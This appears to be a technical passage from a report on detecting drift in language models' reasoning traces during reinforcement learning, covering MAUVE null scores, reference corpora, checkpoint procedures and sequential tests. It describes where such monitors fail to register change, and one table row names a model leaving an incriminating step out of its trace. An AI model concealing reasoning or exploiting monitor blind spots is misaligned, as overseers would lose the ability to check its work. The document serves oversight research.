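A larger sample still helps when $k=n/10$, because the null score varies less. By the same approximation, its standard deviation falls from about 0.008 with 1,000 texts on each side to about 0.004 with 5,000. A checkpoint that scores 0.96 may be as close to human text as this setup can measure, so an overseer who expects a perfect model to score 1 will mistake the gap for drift.

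#### When texts come in groups

The formula assumes that the texts are independent, and it can be far too optimistic when they aren't. *GEMCo* (Steigerwald, Rudolph and colleagues, 2026) studied German e-mail counselling. It repeatedly split 124 real conversations into two halves of 62 and compared the counsellors' replies in one half with those in the other, using 25 clusters and about 162 replies per half.

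The approximation predicts a null score of about 0.93 for independent texts. The actual average over 50 splits was 0.818, with a standard deviation of 0.074. A score that low would require chance differences nearly twice as large as the approximation assumes.

This is probably because replies within a conversation share a topic and usually a counsellor, so 162 replies carry less information than 162 unrelated texts would. Steigerwald and colleagues were right to keep each conversation in one half of the split, because spreading its replies across both halves would have made them look more alike than two new sets of conversations would be.

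Reasoning traces have the same structure. With 16 traces per problem, as in DeepSeek-R1-Zero's training, 5,000 traces cover only about 312 problems. A null score for such traces should be computed with all the human solutions to a problem kept together. The number of problems matters at least as much as the number of traces.

### Scores that move and rankings that hold

Kornhardt and colleagues tested MAUVE's stability by plotting its score for one diffusion language model at many combinations of sample size $n$ and number of clusters $k$. They had 25,000 generated and 25,000 held-out human texts, each 128 tokens long. The score changed with both settings, and with the usual $k=n/10$ it was still changing at 5,000 texts.

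The null calculation suggests why the score can keep changing as $n$ grows with $k=n/10$. The contribution of chance stays level, but the clusters get finer, so they hide less of the real difference between model and human text.

In their test of SOL, which they found more stable, variability fell as they added texts. Up to roughly 5,000 texts, the choice of texts affected the result more than the choice of random directions and weights. That test used web text from a different kind of model, so the two plots aren't directly comparable. Their proven bound on SOL's sampling error is loose. It shrinks as $n^{-1/4}$, so halving it takes 16 times as many texts, though the actual error may fall faster.

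Steigerwald and colleagues warn against comparing MAUVE scores computed at different sample sizes. They trained a language model on counselling conversations written for the study and had it reply at the same points as the real counsellors. With about 162 replies on each side, the model scored 0.742 against human replies, below the human null score of 0.818, which compares human replies with each other. With all 325 on each side, the model scored 0.907. Comparing 0.907 with 0.818 would wrongly suggest that the model's replies were closer to human replies than human replies are to each other.

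The two scores aren't directly comparable, and sample size probably doesn't fully explain the jump between them. With 25 clusters, going from 162 to 325 texts should raise the null score only from about 0.93 to 0.98. The larger comparison also used model and human replies to the same messages, so the topics matched, while the smaller one used different conversations on each side.

Pillutla and colleagues (2021), however, found that their ranking of GPT-2 text hardly changed when they varied the number of clusters from 100 to 5,000.

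Both findings can be true, because a setting can change every score a lot without changing their order. As an extreme case, suppose there are 5,000 texts on each side and 5,000 clusters, each holding exactly two texts. If both sides were samples of the same human text, about half of the clusters would by chance hold two texts from the same side. MAUVE would then be about 0.09, compared with about 0.97 at 500 clusters. Worse text would score even lower, so the ranking could stay the same.

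The 2021 ranking was also easy to preserve, because the scores of most GPT-2 settings differed by much more than the noise of about 0.004. The top two scores differed by only about 0.004, and the scores of successive checkpoints may well be just as close.

### Measuring against human variation

The remedy is to measure how much scores vary among human samples and use that as the unit. Liu and colleagues did this when they compared CHORD with MAUVE and other distances. For human worked solutions and reasoning traces, the procedure would be:

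1. Fix every setting: the encoder, the length at which texts are cut, the number of texts on each side, the number of clusters, the number of k-means restarts and the random seeds.
2. Draw two disjoint sets of $n$ human texts, keeping all texts on the same problem together. Score one against the other exactly as if it came from the model, including a new clustering if the real comparison uses one.
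3. Repeat with many new pairs, and record the mean $\mu_0$ and the standard deviation $\sigma_0$ of the scores.
4. Score the checkpoint's traces against $n$ human texts to get $s$, and compute

$$z=\frac{s-\mu_0}{\sigma_0}$$

For MAUVE, the frontier integral is a better choice of $s$ than the usual score, which is so flat near 1.

With 5,000 independent texts and 500 clusters, the approximation gives a $\mu_0$ of 0.033 and a $\sigma_0$ of 0.0021. A checkpoint with a frontier integral of 0.050 would be about 8 standard deviations above the human average. Measuring both numbers is better than trusting the formula, given what happened with the counselling replies. Twenty pairs give $\sigma_0$ to within about 16%, and 200 pairs to within about 5%.

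The procedure works for any of the distances. For example, the Fréchet distance has its own upward bias in small samples, and subtracting $\mu_0$ removes most of that bias as long as the model's text is about as varied as the human text.

#### Matching the sample sizes

The samples in the human pairs have to be the same size as those in the real comparison. Steigerwald and colleagues show what can go wrong otherwise. In a separate analysis, they sorted passages of counselling into nine categories and found a Jensen–Shannon divergence of 0.0035 between their 86 written conversations and the 124 real ones.

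The observed divergence of 0.0035 was at the 96th percentile of divergences between splits of the real data into 62 and 62 conversations, barely outside normal variation. But those halves were smaller than the collections in the actual comparison, which made their divergences too large. When the researchers instead drew groups of 86 and 124 from the real conversations, the 95th percentile fell to 0.0020, so the observed value was clearly outside normal variation.

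For sides of unequal size $m$ and $n$, the null divergence becomes

$$\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{JSD}]\approx\frac{k-1}{8}\left(\frac1m+\frac1n\right)$$

so the smaller side contributes most of the noise. An overseer who has only 500 human solutions gains little by generating 50,000 traces.

#### What z doesn't measure

A large $z$ is strong evidence of a difference, but the difference may be small. In the example above, the same frontier integral of 0.050 gives a $z$ of 8 with 5,000 texts and about 3.6 with 1,000 texts and 100 clusters. Anyone who reports $z$ should also report the raw score and the sample size.

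Null scores aren't symmetric around their mean either, because divergences can't fall below zero but are occasionally very high. Steigerwald and colleagues therefore report a percentile instead of $z$. The asymmetry is greater with few clusters and slight with 500.

### Bootstrap intervals and permutation tests

The null scores describe variation among human samples, while a bootstrap estimates the uncertainty in a checkpoint's own score. You draw $n$ texts with replacement from the human sample and $n$ from the model's, recompute the score, and repeat a few hundred times or more. If texts come in groups, you draw whole groups, as Steigerwald and colleagues did when they resampled conversations 10,000 times.

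Bootstrapping inflates histogram-based distances because the original samples already differ by chance, and resampling adds more chance differences of about the same size. With $k=n/10$, two samples of the same human text have a divergence of about 0.025, but their bootstrap versions average about 0.05. An interval made from the middle 95% of the bootstrap values could therefore lie entirely above the original divergence.

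The counselling study estimated a divergence of 0.0035, with an interval from 0.0022 to 0.0070 that extends much further above the estimate than below it. Extra noise of this kind would have that effect, though skewness may also contribute. It is safer to use the bootstrap only for the spread of the score and to keep the original estimate as the centre.

Extra noise is much less misleading when two collections are compared against the same reference, because it affects both. For each of 200 bootstrap samples, Liu and colleagues drew original passages at random and compared their damaged versions with their harmless paraphrases, so an unusual passage affected both sides of the comparison. For two checkpoints that answered the same problems, one could resample the problems in the same way and compute the difference between the checkpoints' scores each time.

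A permutation test answers a narrower question: could these two collections come from the same distribution? It works by shuffling the labels.

1. Compute the frontier integral between the two collections.
2. Pool the texts, randomly relabel half of them as the first collection, and compute it again.
3. Repeat $B$ times. If $r$ of the shuffled values are at least as large as the original, the p-value is $(r+1)/(B+1)$.

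With 999 shuffles, the smallest possible p-value is 0.001. The test takes little compute for MAUVE's histograms because k-means doesn't use the labels, so the same clustering works for every shuffle and only the counts change. If both collections contain an answer to each problem, the shuffle should swap labels within each problem so that differences between problems don't affect the result.

Testing whether a checkpoint's text differs from human text is rarely informative, since model text already differs from human text before reinforcement learning begins. With enough traces, the test will reject equality at every checkpoint, including the first. The test is more useful for comparing a later checkpoint with the starting model, because those two may not differ. Even then, a small p-value shows only that the traces have changed, and the change could be toward human writing.

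## Choosing the human-written reference

Every score depends on which human texts the model's text is compared with. The choice is easy for web articles. Researchers cut a human article after its opening, let the model continue it, and compare the model's continuation with the original, so the two texts share a topic, a genre and a length. Reasoning traces have no such counterpart, because people seldom write down their thoughts while they work on a problem. When they write up the solution afterwards, they leave out the false starts.

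People also produce far less of this kind of text at a time. The longest traces DeepSeek-R1-Zero could write early in its training were about 24,000 words, which would take a person two hours and 40 minutes to say at 150 words a minute.

### What people write and say while reasoning

Textbook and competition solutions are plentiful and usually correct. MATH, a widely used dataset, has 12,500 competition problems with full solutions. But their writers knew the answer before they began to write, so the solutions contain no doubts, wrong turns or second checks. A reasoning trace that opens with "Okay, let's see" is therefore far from this text even before reinforcement learning has changed how the model writes.

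Paid annotators write simpler steps that are just as tidy. GSM8K has about 8,500 school problems, each with a solution of a few lines. It's worth checking who wrote the steps in any dataset of this kind. *Chain-of-Thought as a Lens* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) compares models with 1,024 reference chains for science questions. The paper calls these chains "human-written" in one place, but the researchers hand-picked them from good model output. The much larger dataset in *Reasoning with OmniThought* (2025) has over two million traces for 708,000 problems, and DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B wrote all of them.

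Forum discussions are closer in tone to a reasoning trace, since people post half-finished attempts and correct each other. But a thread has several authors, all writing for readers. Recent posts may also include machine-written text, so an older collection is safer.

The nearest human equivalent to model reasoning text is probably a think-aloud transcript. Psychologists ask people to say whatever goes through their minds as they solve a problem, and transcribe the recording. *Scaling up the think-aloud method* (Wurgaft, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) did this with the Game of 24, in which players combine four numbers to make 24. *Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs* (Li, Kargupta and colleagues, 2025) used story, diagnosis and case-analysis problems that need no expertise. *Large Language Models as Students Who Think Aloud* (Borchers, Vie and Azevedo, 2026) used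 an open dataset of students working on chemistry problems with tutoring software.

| Collection | Kind of text | Size | False starts left in |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | Competition solutions | 12,500 solutions | No |
| GSM8K | Annotators' steps | About 8,500 solutions | No |
| Wurgaft and colleagues | Speech, number puzzles | 4,947 transcripts, 541 people, 199 problems | Yes |
| Li and colleagues | Speech, everyday problems | 1,346 transcripts, 236 people, 30 problems | Yes |
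| Borchers and colleagues | Speech, chemistry | 630 utterances, 10 students | Yes |

The think-aloud collections contain fewer independent samples than their transcript counts suggest, because transcripts about the same problem resemble each other. Li and colleagues have about 45 transcripts for each of their 30 problems, so splitting the collection by problem to get a null score would leave 15 problems on each side. The transcripts are also short. The median in Li and colleagues' collection is 326 words, and Wurgaft and colleagues stopped each attempt after three minutes.

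Transcribed speech has its own problems. Wurgaft and colleagues used an automatic transcriber that tends to turn silence into stock phrases such as "Thank you." They discarded 1,240 of 6,400 recordings for containing nothing relevant to the game. Transcripts also lack the equations and line breaks of a typical trace, so an encoder might separate the two collections by layout alone. Thinking aloud doesn't seem to distort the reasoning much. People who did it solved 49% of the problems, compared with 53% for people who worked silently, and both groups found the same problems hard.

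Language models don't naturally write like people thinking aloud, even when told to. Borchers and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 a student's last remark and asked it to continue as a novice would. When the remark was "Two atoms", it began "Alright, let me try to lay this out step by step" and went on to solve the whole problem. Its continuations were longer than the students' and followed much more closely from the preceding remark. GPT-4.1 is an ordinary chat model with no reasoning trace, but the result suggests that a model could start far from think-aloud text for reasons unrelated to outcome-based training.

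A less obvious choice is whether to include people's failed attempts in the reference. Li and colleagues had GPT-4.1 rate each transcript for 28 elements of reasoning, on a scale from 0 to 2. Logical coherence averaged 1.81 in people's correct attempts and 1.02 in their incorrect ones, while the models averaged 1.90 over all attempts. Judging from the overall human average, only about four in ten human attempts succeeded. If the reference includes the failures, a model could appear to move away from human text just by getting more answers right. Keeping only the successful attempts avoids this but leaves roughly 500 transcripts.

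The Game of 24 may be the best place to start. Its answers are easy to check, so a model can learn it from outcome rewards alone, and nearly 5,000 transcripts of people talking through its puzzles already exist. The task is narrow, though, so a model that reasons normally about four small numbers might still reason strangely about geometry.

### When genre and length swamp the score

*Don't Repeat Yourself* (Weidmann, Roush and colleagues, 2026) shows how a poorly matched reference can lower MAUVE scores. The study compared DRY, a rule that discourages a model from continuing a passage it has already written, with other ways to stop repetition. Three small models wrote dialogue, stories and formatted text, and the researchers used MAUVE to compare this output with Wikipedia passages, with 293 texts on each side. Average scores for the methods ranged from 0.062 to 0.095. Weidmann and colleagues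 attribute these low values to the difference in genre and use the scores only to rank the methods.

Even the ranking is doubtful. DRY scored highest, at 0.095, against 0.077 for untreated text. But a placebo that disturbed word choice at random, about as often as DRY does, scored 0.085 without reducing repetition. On one of the three models, the placebo scored higher than DRY, 0.099 to 0.091. The paper also states that a presence penalty, which discourages any word that has already appeared, moved the text further from human writing, but its table lists 0.086 for that method, above the score for untreated text. Differences this small are probably weak evidence of how human-like the text is.

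Human text can look just as foreign when the reference is wrong. In a second analysis of their German counselling e-mails, Steigerwald and colleagues computed MAUVE on whole messages, all of them by human writers:

| Comparison | MAUVE |
|---|---|
| Random halves of the real e-mails | 0.940 |
| Real e-mails and fictional cases by two counsellors | 0.654 |
| Real e-mails and role-played sessions | 0.195 |
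| Short half and long half of the real e-mails | 0.060 |
| Real e-mails and English-language counselling | 0.004–0.005 |

In the role-played sessions, professional counsellors and trained students exchange e-mails in the same language about the same kinds of problems, yet the sessions score only 0.195. The English conversations score at MAUVE's floor, as gibberish would.

The score of 0.060 comes from splitting one set of real e-mails at the median length and comparing the two halves. The encoder settings may explain some of the difference between them. The encoder read at most 512 tokens and represented each e-mail by the vector at the last token it read, so the vector was taken at the sign-off for a short e-mail and at the cutoff for a long one. Long and short e-mails surely differ in content as well.

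Length was therefore a likely explanation for the role-played sessions' score, since their messages are shorter than the real ones. Steigerwald and colleagues drew a new sample of the real e-mails with matching lengths, but the score only went from 0.195 to 0.196. They attributed the distance to the style of the role-play and to case descriptions that several pairs of writers had shared. A difference in length can separate two collections almost completely, but matching the lengths may barely change the score if something else also separates them. Anyone comparing traces with human solutions would have to match them on several properties at once.

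### Why a low score hardly moves

A large initial distance also makes later changes harder to see. MAUVE converts each error into $e^{-c\,\mathrm{KL}}$, with $c=5$. If the KL divergence rises from 0 to 0.2, this value falls from 1 to 0.37. The same increase from 0.45 to 0.65 lowers the value only from 0.11 to 0.04, about a tenth as much.

Suppose that a certain share of a model's text follows the human distribution exactly and the rest lands in clusters with no human text. Ignoring sampling noise, the scores are:

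| Share matching human text | MAUVE, c = 5 | MAUVE, c = 1 | Frontier integral |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 90% | 0.92 | 0.995 | 0.05 |
| 20% | 0.048 | 0.72 | 0.60 |
| 10% | 0.019 | 0.64 | 0.74 |
| 0% | 0.004 | 0.50 | 1 |

When the matching share falls from 100% to 90%, the usual score drops by more than 0.08. When it falls from 20% to 10%, which halves the remaining human-like text, the score drops by only 0.03. On this scale, the whole range Weidmann and colleagues report corresponds to matching shares between about 23% and 30%.

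A smaller $c$ spreads out the low end but flattens the top even more. The frontier integral seems the better choice because it responds well at both ends. Both methods magnify the noise along with the change, however, and like the usual score, they stop changing once the collections share no clusters.

Reducing the initial distance is better. An overseer can give each checkpoint the same problems that the human writers solved, which removes differences in topic. Differences in length are harder to remove, because no human-written solution is as long as a 10,000-word trace. Cutting all the texts into windows of equal length partly solves this.

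### A close match from chat

With a well-matched reference, model text can score close to the maximum. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (Kang, Wright and colleagues, 2026) had models write the human user's next message in online conversations, and compared these messages with what the real users had written at the same points. It used 1,024 conversations from each of three sources: Reddit and two collections of chats with AI assistants, WildChat and LMSYS.

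The study compared base models, which had learned only to predict text, with instruction-tuned models and two reasoning models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B.

| MAUVE against real users | Reddit | WildChat | LMSYS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base models | 0.96–0.97 | 0.86–0.97 | 0.82–0.95 |
| Instruction-tuned models | 0.41–0.90 | 0.46–0.78 | 0.59–0.76 |
| Reasoning models | 0.75–0.78 | 0.85–0.87 | 0.82–0.83 |

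Only one base model, Llama-3.1-8B, scored below 0.95, and only on the two chat collections. The other scores are about as high as this test allows, since the null score with these settings would be around 0.97. This leaves plenty of room for scores to fall, so the effect of later training is easy to see.

This doesn't imply a similar result for reasoning traces. Real chat messages, such as "What version are you" and "do you know llama.cpp?", are short and addressed to someone. Base models were trained on huge numbers of such messages, but very few records of people thinking for an hour. Kang and colleagues also removed any reasoning before computing the scores, so the reasoning models' scores describe only their final messages. Outcome-based rewards are also only one part of the later training that separates those models from the base models.

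The match was also much worse in two other collections, where the user had a task such as planning a trip or booking a restaurant, and base models scored between 0.46 and 0.71. In the booking conversations, both instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models scored higher than their base versions.

In the same study, the larger reasoning model had a MAUVE score of 0.87 on WildChat, higher than every instruction-tuned model, but its replies were more repetitive. By one measure of variety, its eight replies to each conversation were equivalent to 3.3 distinct ones, compared with 4.0 to 5.5 for the instruction-tuned models. The MAUVE score didn't reflect this repetition because it was calculated from one reply per conversation. If training made a model solve each problem in just one way, a comparison using one trace per problem could fail to detect the change.

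### A human corpus or an early checkpoint

Instead of human text, an overseer can use the model's own earlier text as the reference. They can save a checkpoint from before reinforcement learning, have it solve a fixed set of problems, and measure how far later checkpoints' traces on those problems move from the originals. The texts start out matched in genre, topic and layout. Comparing two samples of the early checkpoint's traces gives the null score, which is the score to expect when there is no drift.

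The choice of reference can greatly affect how visible drift is. Suppose the average embedding of the early traces is 10 units from the human average, mostly because one collection is typed and the other spoken. Training then adds a strange habit that shifts the traces' average by 1 unit in a perpendicular direction. This raises the squared distance from the early checkpoint from 0 to 1, but the squared distance from the human average only from 100 to 101, which would be easy to overlook.

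Weidmann and colleagues used both kinds of reference, though on different models. With Wikipedia as the reference, text generated with the presence penalty was barely distinguishable from untreated text. In tests on two larger models, they used each model's own untreated output as the reference, and the same penalty lowered MAUVE to 0.52 and 0.58. The penalty had probably changed the text in the Wikipedia comparison too, but the difference in genre obscured the change. DRY scored 0.96 and 0.97 in the tests on the larger models, which may mean no change, since two samples of untreated text would probably score about the same. Weidmann and colleagues note that comparisons with the two references measure different things and may rank the methods differently.

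Distance from the early checkpoint doesn't show which way the text has moved. Suppose people write 90% of their traces in full sentences and 10% in clipped notes, while the early checkpoint writes half in each style. One later checkpoint matches the human split, and another reverses it, with 90% in notes. Both have a frontier integral of 0.14 from the early checkpoint. The first has a frontier integral of 0 from the human reference, and the second has one of 0.51.

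The early checkpoint may also have drifted already. Developers often begin training a new model on traces from an older one, and those traces may contain nonsense. DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ, for example, wrote all the traces in *Reasoning with OmniThought*, and Jose found that both models mix nonsense into their reasoning. A model that had learned to do the same from such traces would do it from the start, so comparing it with its own early checkpoint would not show this as drift.

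The early checkpoint is the better reference for detecting that the model's reasoning text has changed. A human corpus covering the same problems is still needed to tell whether the change is away from human writing. If the two comparisons give different results, reading the traces that moved furthest from the early checkpoint is likely to be more informative than computing a third score.

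## Detecting gradual drift across training checkpoints

No published study appears to have tracked MAUVE, a Fréchet distance, or precision and recall on reasoning traces over successive reinforcement learning checkpoints, so the procedure and calculations below are inferences, mostly from work on ordinary prose. The closest study is *Bridging VLMs and Embodied Intelligence with Deliberate Practice Policy Optimization* (2025), which alternated reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning and embedded the model's outputs after each stage. The centre of the embeddings moved clearly in the first round and much less in the second. But the study reduced the embeddings to two dimensions with t-SNE, a plotting method that doesn't preserve distances between groups, and didn't compare the outputs with human text.

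### How much reinforcement learning changes the text

Meng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse but Critical*, compared Qwen2.5-32B before and after outcome-based reinforcement learning. They measured how much the two models' next-token predictions differed at every token of the trained model's traces on competition problems. The predictions were almost the same at more than 83% of positions with one training recipe, and at more than 98% with a more cautious one. Supervised fine-tuning changed predictions at many more positions.

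An embedding of the whole trace may move more than these figures suggest, because small changes in prediction add up. The KL divergence between two models' traces is the sum of the divergences at each token. If 2% of the positions in a 1,000-token trace contribute 0.1 each and the rest contribute nothing, the total is 2, which is large. A single different word can also change the rest of the trace. When Meng and colleagues generated text with the original model but took fewer than 4% of the tokens from the cautiously trained one, accuracy rose from about 8% to about 25%, the trained model's own level.

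Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) also found in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* that reinforcement learning changes a model less than supervised fine-tuning does. On mathematics questions, reinforcement learning shifted the internal states of Qwen3-14B by 8.5 units on average, compared with 19.2 and 21.4 for two versions trained with supervised fine-tuning. The words whose probabilities changed most were mainly connectives such as "But" and "So".

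This result is compatible with Sullivan and Koller's finding that small Llama and Gemma models wrote less legible traces after reinforcement learning than after supervised fine-tuning, because one result concerns distance from the starting checkpoint and the other concerns distance from human writing. Supervised fine-tuning can move a model far from its starting point, toward the worked solutions it imitates, while reinforcement learning moves it less, but in a direction nobody chose. The models also differ, since the larger ones could already do much of what training rewarded. A small distance from the starting checkpoint is therefore some evidence, but not proof, that the text is still close to human writing.

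### Scoring every checkpoint the same way

A workable procedure would be:

1. Before training starts, set aside two groups of problems, one that training will use and one that it never will.
2. Have every checkpoint answer the same problems with the same prompt wording, temperature, length limit and number of attempts. Collect several separate batches from the starting checkpoint.
3. Cut the traces into windows that the encoder can read in full, and take the same number of windows from each trace.
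4. Fit the principal components and the clusters once, on a pool of human text, traces from the starting checkpoint and traces from later in the run. Keep those texts out of the scoring.
5. Compare each checkpoint's histogram with the starting checkpoint's and with the human reference's, and convert each divergence to a null-standardised score.
6. Damage copies of the starting checkpoint's traces by known amounts and score them too.
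7. Test for a trend with a method that allows for repeated testing.
8. Read traces from the clusters that have grown most.

Training affects the two groups of problems differently. *Detecting RLVR Training Data via Structural Convergence of Reasoning* (2026) found that a model's answers to problems it had trained on became more alike, while its answers to unseen problems stayed varied. If the score rises only on the training problems, the model has probably settled on fixed ways of solving them. A rise on both groups is better evidence of a general change in how it writes.

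Encoders can also truncate text without warning. *ACTG-ARL* (2025) lists five popular encoders with default limits of 75 to 256 tokens, so an overseer who kept the defaults would score little more than the opening of each trace. It also found that weaker encoders gave higher MAUVE scores to the same synthetic text, which makes a high score from a weak encoder hard to trust.

Refitting the clusters for every pair of collections would make the scores incomparable. For example, geometry traces written in clipped notes might share a cluster with geometry traces written in full sentences in one fit, but form their own cluster in the next. The divergence would then rise even though the text had not changed.

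Fitting the clusters once works well after a run has finished, because the pool can include traces from the whole run. Live monitoring is harder because a kind of text that appears later has no cluster of its own, so k-means assigns it to the nearest existing one. If the new text is all alike, the divergence can still detect most of the change. For example, if such text makes up 5% of the model's traces and lands in a single cluster that holds 0.2% of the reference text, the Jensen–Shannon divergence rises by about 0.015, compared with 0.018 if it had its own clusters. But if the new text scatters over the old clusters in their usual proportions, the divergence doesn't rise at all. An overseer can guard against this by putting artificially damaged traces in the pool and by recording how far each trace lies from its nearest cluster centre.

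#### Calibrating with known damage

A null-standardised score of 8 is hard to interpret by itself, so the overseer compares it with scores from artificial drift. The overseer replaces 1%, 2%, 5% and 10% of the starting checkpoint's traces with gibberish, scores each mixture and plots the score against the percentage replaced. The curve might show that a later checkpoint is about as far from the start as a mixture with 3% gibberish would be, which doesn't mean that the checkpoint contains any gibberish. Separate curves for deleted articles, foreign words and harmless paraphrases would show how much this comparison depends on the kind of change.

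*A Dominant Supplier Slows Recursive Drift More Than It Steers It* (2026) uses a similar idea to study models that learn from other models' text. It finds the generation at which a standard run had the same rate of function words as one group's output, so the result is a number of generations. It also places a second standard run, with a different random seed, on the same curve to measure how much the result varies by chance. Anyone with two training runs could do the same with checkpoints.

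### How small a change is detectable

Suppose that a share $\varepsilon$ of the model's traces moves to clusters that contain no human text, while the rest keep the human distribution. The Jensen–Shannon divergence is then

$$\tfrac12\Big[-\ln\big(1-\tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\big)\Big]+\tfrac12\Big[(1-\varepsilon)\ln\frac{1-\varepsilon}{1-\varepsilon/2}+\varepsilon\ln 2\Big]$$

This is about 0.018 for $\varepsilon = 0.05$. With 500 clusters and 5,000 independent traces in each sample, two samples from the same distribution have an average divergence of 0.025. The drifted checkpoint would therefore score about 0.043, and more than half of that would be due to chance.

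What matters is how much the chance part varies. By the approximation behind the null score, its standard deviation is

$$\sigma_0\approx\frac{\sqrt{2(k-1)}}{4n}$$

or 0.0016 here. A rise of 0.018 is about eleven times that, so the drift is easy to detect even though it is smaller than the null mean. With 300 traces and 30 clusters the null mean is nearly the same, but the standard deviation is 0.0063 and the same drift is under three standard deviations.

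| Traces in new clusters | Rise in divergence | n = 5,000, k = 500 | n = 1,000, k = 100 | n = 300, k = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.0035 | 2.2 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| 2% | 0.0070 | 4.4 | 2.0 | 1.1 |
| 5% | 0.018 | 11.2 | 5.0 | 2.8 |
| 10% | 0.036 | 22.8 | 10.2 | 5.7 |

The last three columns give the rise, measured in null standard deviations. These values are close to a best case because they hold only if the encoder and clusters separate strange traces perfectly. If a real encoder left half of the strange traces among normal ones, the values in the 2% row would drop to those in the 1% row.

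Using the same problems for both samples should make the null mean and standard deviation lower than the formulas give, because neither sample can then have more geometry problems than the other by chance.

But a small set of problems still limits how well the result generalizes to other problems. If the model writes gibberish on about 16 of 312 problems and on none of the others, the share is 5% in this set, but it could easily be 3% or 7% in another set of 312.

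#### A slight change in every trace

If a slight change of style moves no trace into a different cluster, the true divergence between the cluster distributions stays at zero, however many traces an overseer collects. Gradual drift probably looks more like this than like a sudden 5% of gibberish.

In practice a few traces near the cluster boundaries would cross, but that doesn't help much. If training shifts all the embeddings by 0.1 standard deviations along one direction, the divergence would be about 0.00125 even if the clusters captured position along that direction perfectly. With 5,000 traces and 500 clusters, that is less than one standard deviation of the divergence estimates expected without drift.

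Distances that use the embeddings directly can do better, but only if the shift is spread over many directions. With 768 independent directions, each with variance 1, and 5,000 traces in each sample, a shift of 0.1 in every direction adds 7.7 to the squared distance between the two averages. The noise in that distance has a standard deviation of about 0.016, so the change would be unmistakable. A shift of 0.1 in just one direction adds only 0.01, which is less than one standard deviation of the noise. An overseer who knew which direction to check would still find that shift, at five standard errors.

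So a narrow, known change calls for a narrow measure, and a general distance is mainly useful when nobody knows what to look for.

### Testing at every checkpoint

If an overseer tests 20 checkpoints with a 5% false alarm rate per test, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%, assuming the tests are independent. The simplest correction is to divide the 5% by the number of planned tests, which gives each of the 20 tests a false alarm rate of 0.25%.

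If the analysis can wait until the run ends, a single test of the slope is better. Suppose gibberish rises steadily from 0% to 1% of traces over 20 checkpoints. The score at the last checkpoint alone is 2.2 null standard deviations from the start. If the noise at different checkpoints is independent, a straight line fitted to all 20 scores has a slope about 3.0 standard errors from zero, or 4.6 with 50 checkpoints. Shuffling traces between checkpoints, within each problem, gives a p-value for the slope without assuming independence.

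For live monitoring, Richter, He and colleagues (2024), in *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, provide a test that stays valid however often someone checks it. It works like a series of bets against the claim that the model hasn't changed. Each prompt goes to both the original and the current model, and a scoring function gives each output a number between 0 and 1. A small neural network $\phi$, trained only on earlier prompts, bets on how the two models' scores will differ. The bettor starts with a wealth of 1, which each prompt multiplies by

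$$\frac{1+\phi(b)-\phi(b')}{e^{\epsilon}}$$

where $b$ and $b'$ are the original and current models' scores and $\epsilon$ is the amount of change the overseer will tolerate. If the true change is within the tolerance, the chance that wealth ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. Reaching 20 is the alarm.

Suppose $\phi(b)=0.2$ and $\phi(b')=-0.2$ on every prompt. With no tolerance, wealth grows by a factor of 1.4 per prompt and passes 20 at the ninth prompt. With a tolerance of $\epsilon=0.1$, it passes 20 at the thirteenth.

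Richter and colleagues fine-tuned models to remove their safety training and ran the test on toxicity ratings of the outputs. It detected even the checkpoints closest to the original almost 80% of the time within 2,000 samples, with a false alarm rate below 5%. Checkpoints further from the original took fewer samples to detect.

The tolerance is useful for reasoning traces because some change is certain, and the overseer wants to know whether there is too much. But the test needs a score for each output, and MAUVE or a Fréchet distance is defined only for a collection of outputs. The score could be a legibility rating, the share of function words, or a binary value that is 1 if the trace falls outside the region of human text and 0 otherwise. Each batch also needs new traces from the original model, since reusing one stored set would break the test's guarantee.

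### Which measures respond to which changes

The table applies the earlier evidence to the kinds of change that researchers have reported in reasoning traces. "Whole-trace" means one vector for the entire trace.

| Change | Should respond | Probably won't respond | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Articles and small verbs disappear | Function-word rate; MAUVE with ELECTRA | MAUVE with GPT-2; encoders built for meaning | Human prose with articles deleted |
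| Sentences or words repeat | Nearly every distance; a count of doubled words | Averages of ratings for other qualities | Prose with repeated sentences; doubled words untested |
| Foreign words appear | Script counts; language identification | Whole-trace distances, if the words are few | Inference |
| A familiar word changes meaning | Reading the word in context; perhaps a prompted large encoder | MAUVE, Fréchet, MMD, precision and recall | Inference from contradictions and reversed causes in prose |
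| One unreadable stretch in a normal trace | Precision or perplexity on short windows | Whole-trace averages; GPT-2's last token, unless the stretch is at the end | Prose with ten damaged tokens; arithmetic for long traces |
| A few traces are wholly unreadable | Frontier integral or Jensen–Shannon divergence with thousands of traces; precision | MMD below a few per cent; recall, which may even rise | Calculation and artificial data |
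| The model uses fewer approaches | Coverage; recall, later; a count of distinct approaches | Precision; perplexity | Artificial data; counts on mathematics after reinforcement learning |
| More checking, fewer hypotheses | Counts of each kind of step | Unclear for every distance | Counts at three stages of training |
| Traces get longer | Most distances, though Fréchet may fall | Rates per word | Prose of different lengths |
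| The model leaves out an incriminating step | Tests of whether the trace is complete | All the distances | Inference |

Only two rows are based on reasoning text, and neither study computed an embedding distance. *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?* (2026) counted how many different approaches a model found in 16 attempts at a mathematics problem. Every model trained by reinforcement learning found fewer than the base model, and the number kept falling as training continued. Training methods designed to preserve variety didn't significantly help, apparently because they preserved variety of wording rather than of approach. Similarly, if an encoder responds mainly to wording, recall could stay level while the model uses fewer and fewer approaches.

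A single distance can mislead when a model's habits change in different directions. In *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary*, the base model proposed a hypothesis 0.02 times per trace on hard problems, the version trained on worked examples 2.02 times, and the version after reinforcement learning 0.59 times. Reinforcement learning moved this rate back toward the base model's. But the sequence of checking, computing and checking again became more frequent at each stage, going from 0.00 to 0.57 to 1.40 times per trace. After reinforcement learning, the distance from the base model could rise, fall or barely change, depending on which habit the encoder weights more.

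### Simpler and more direct checks

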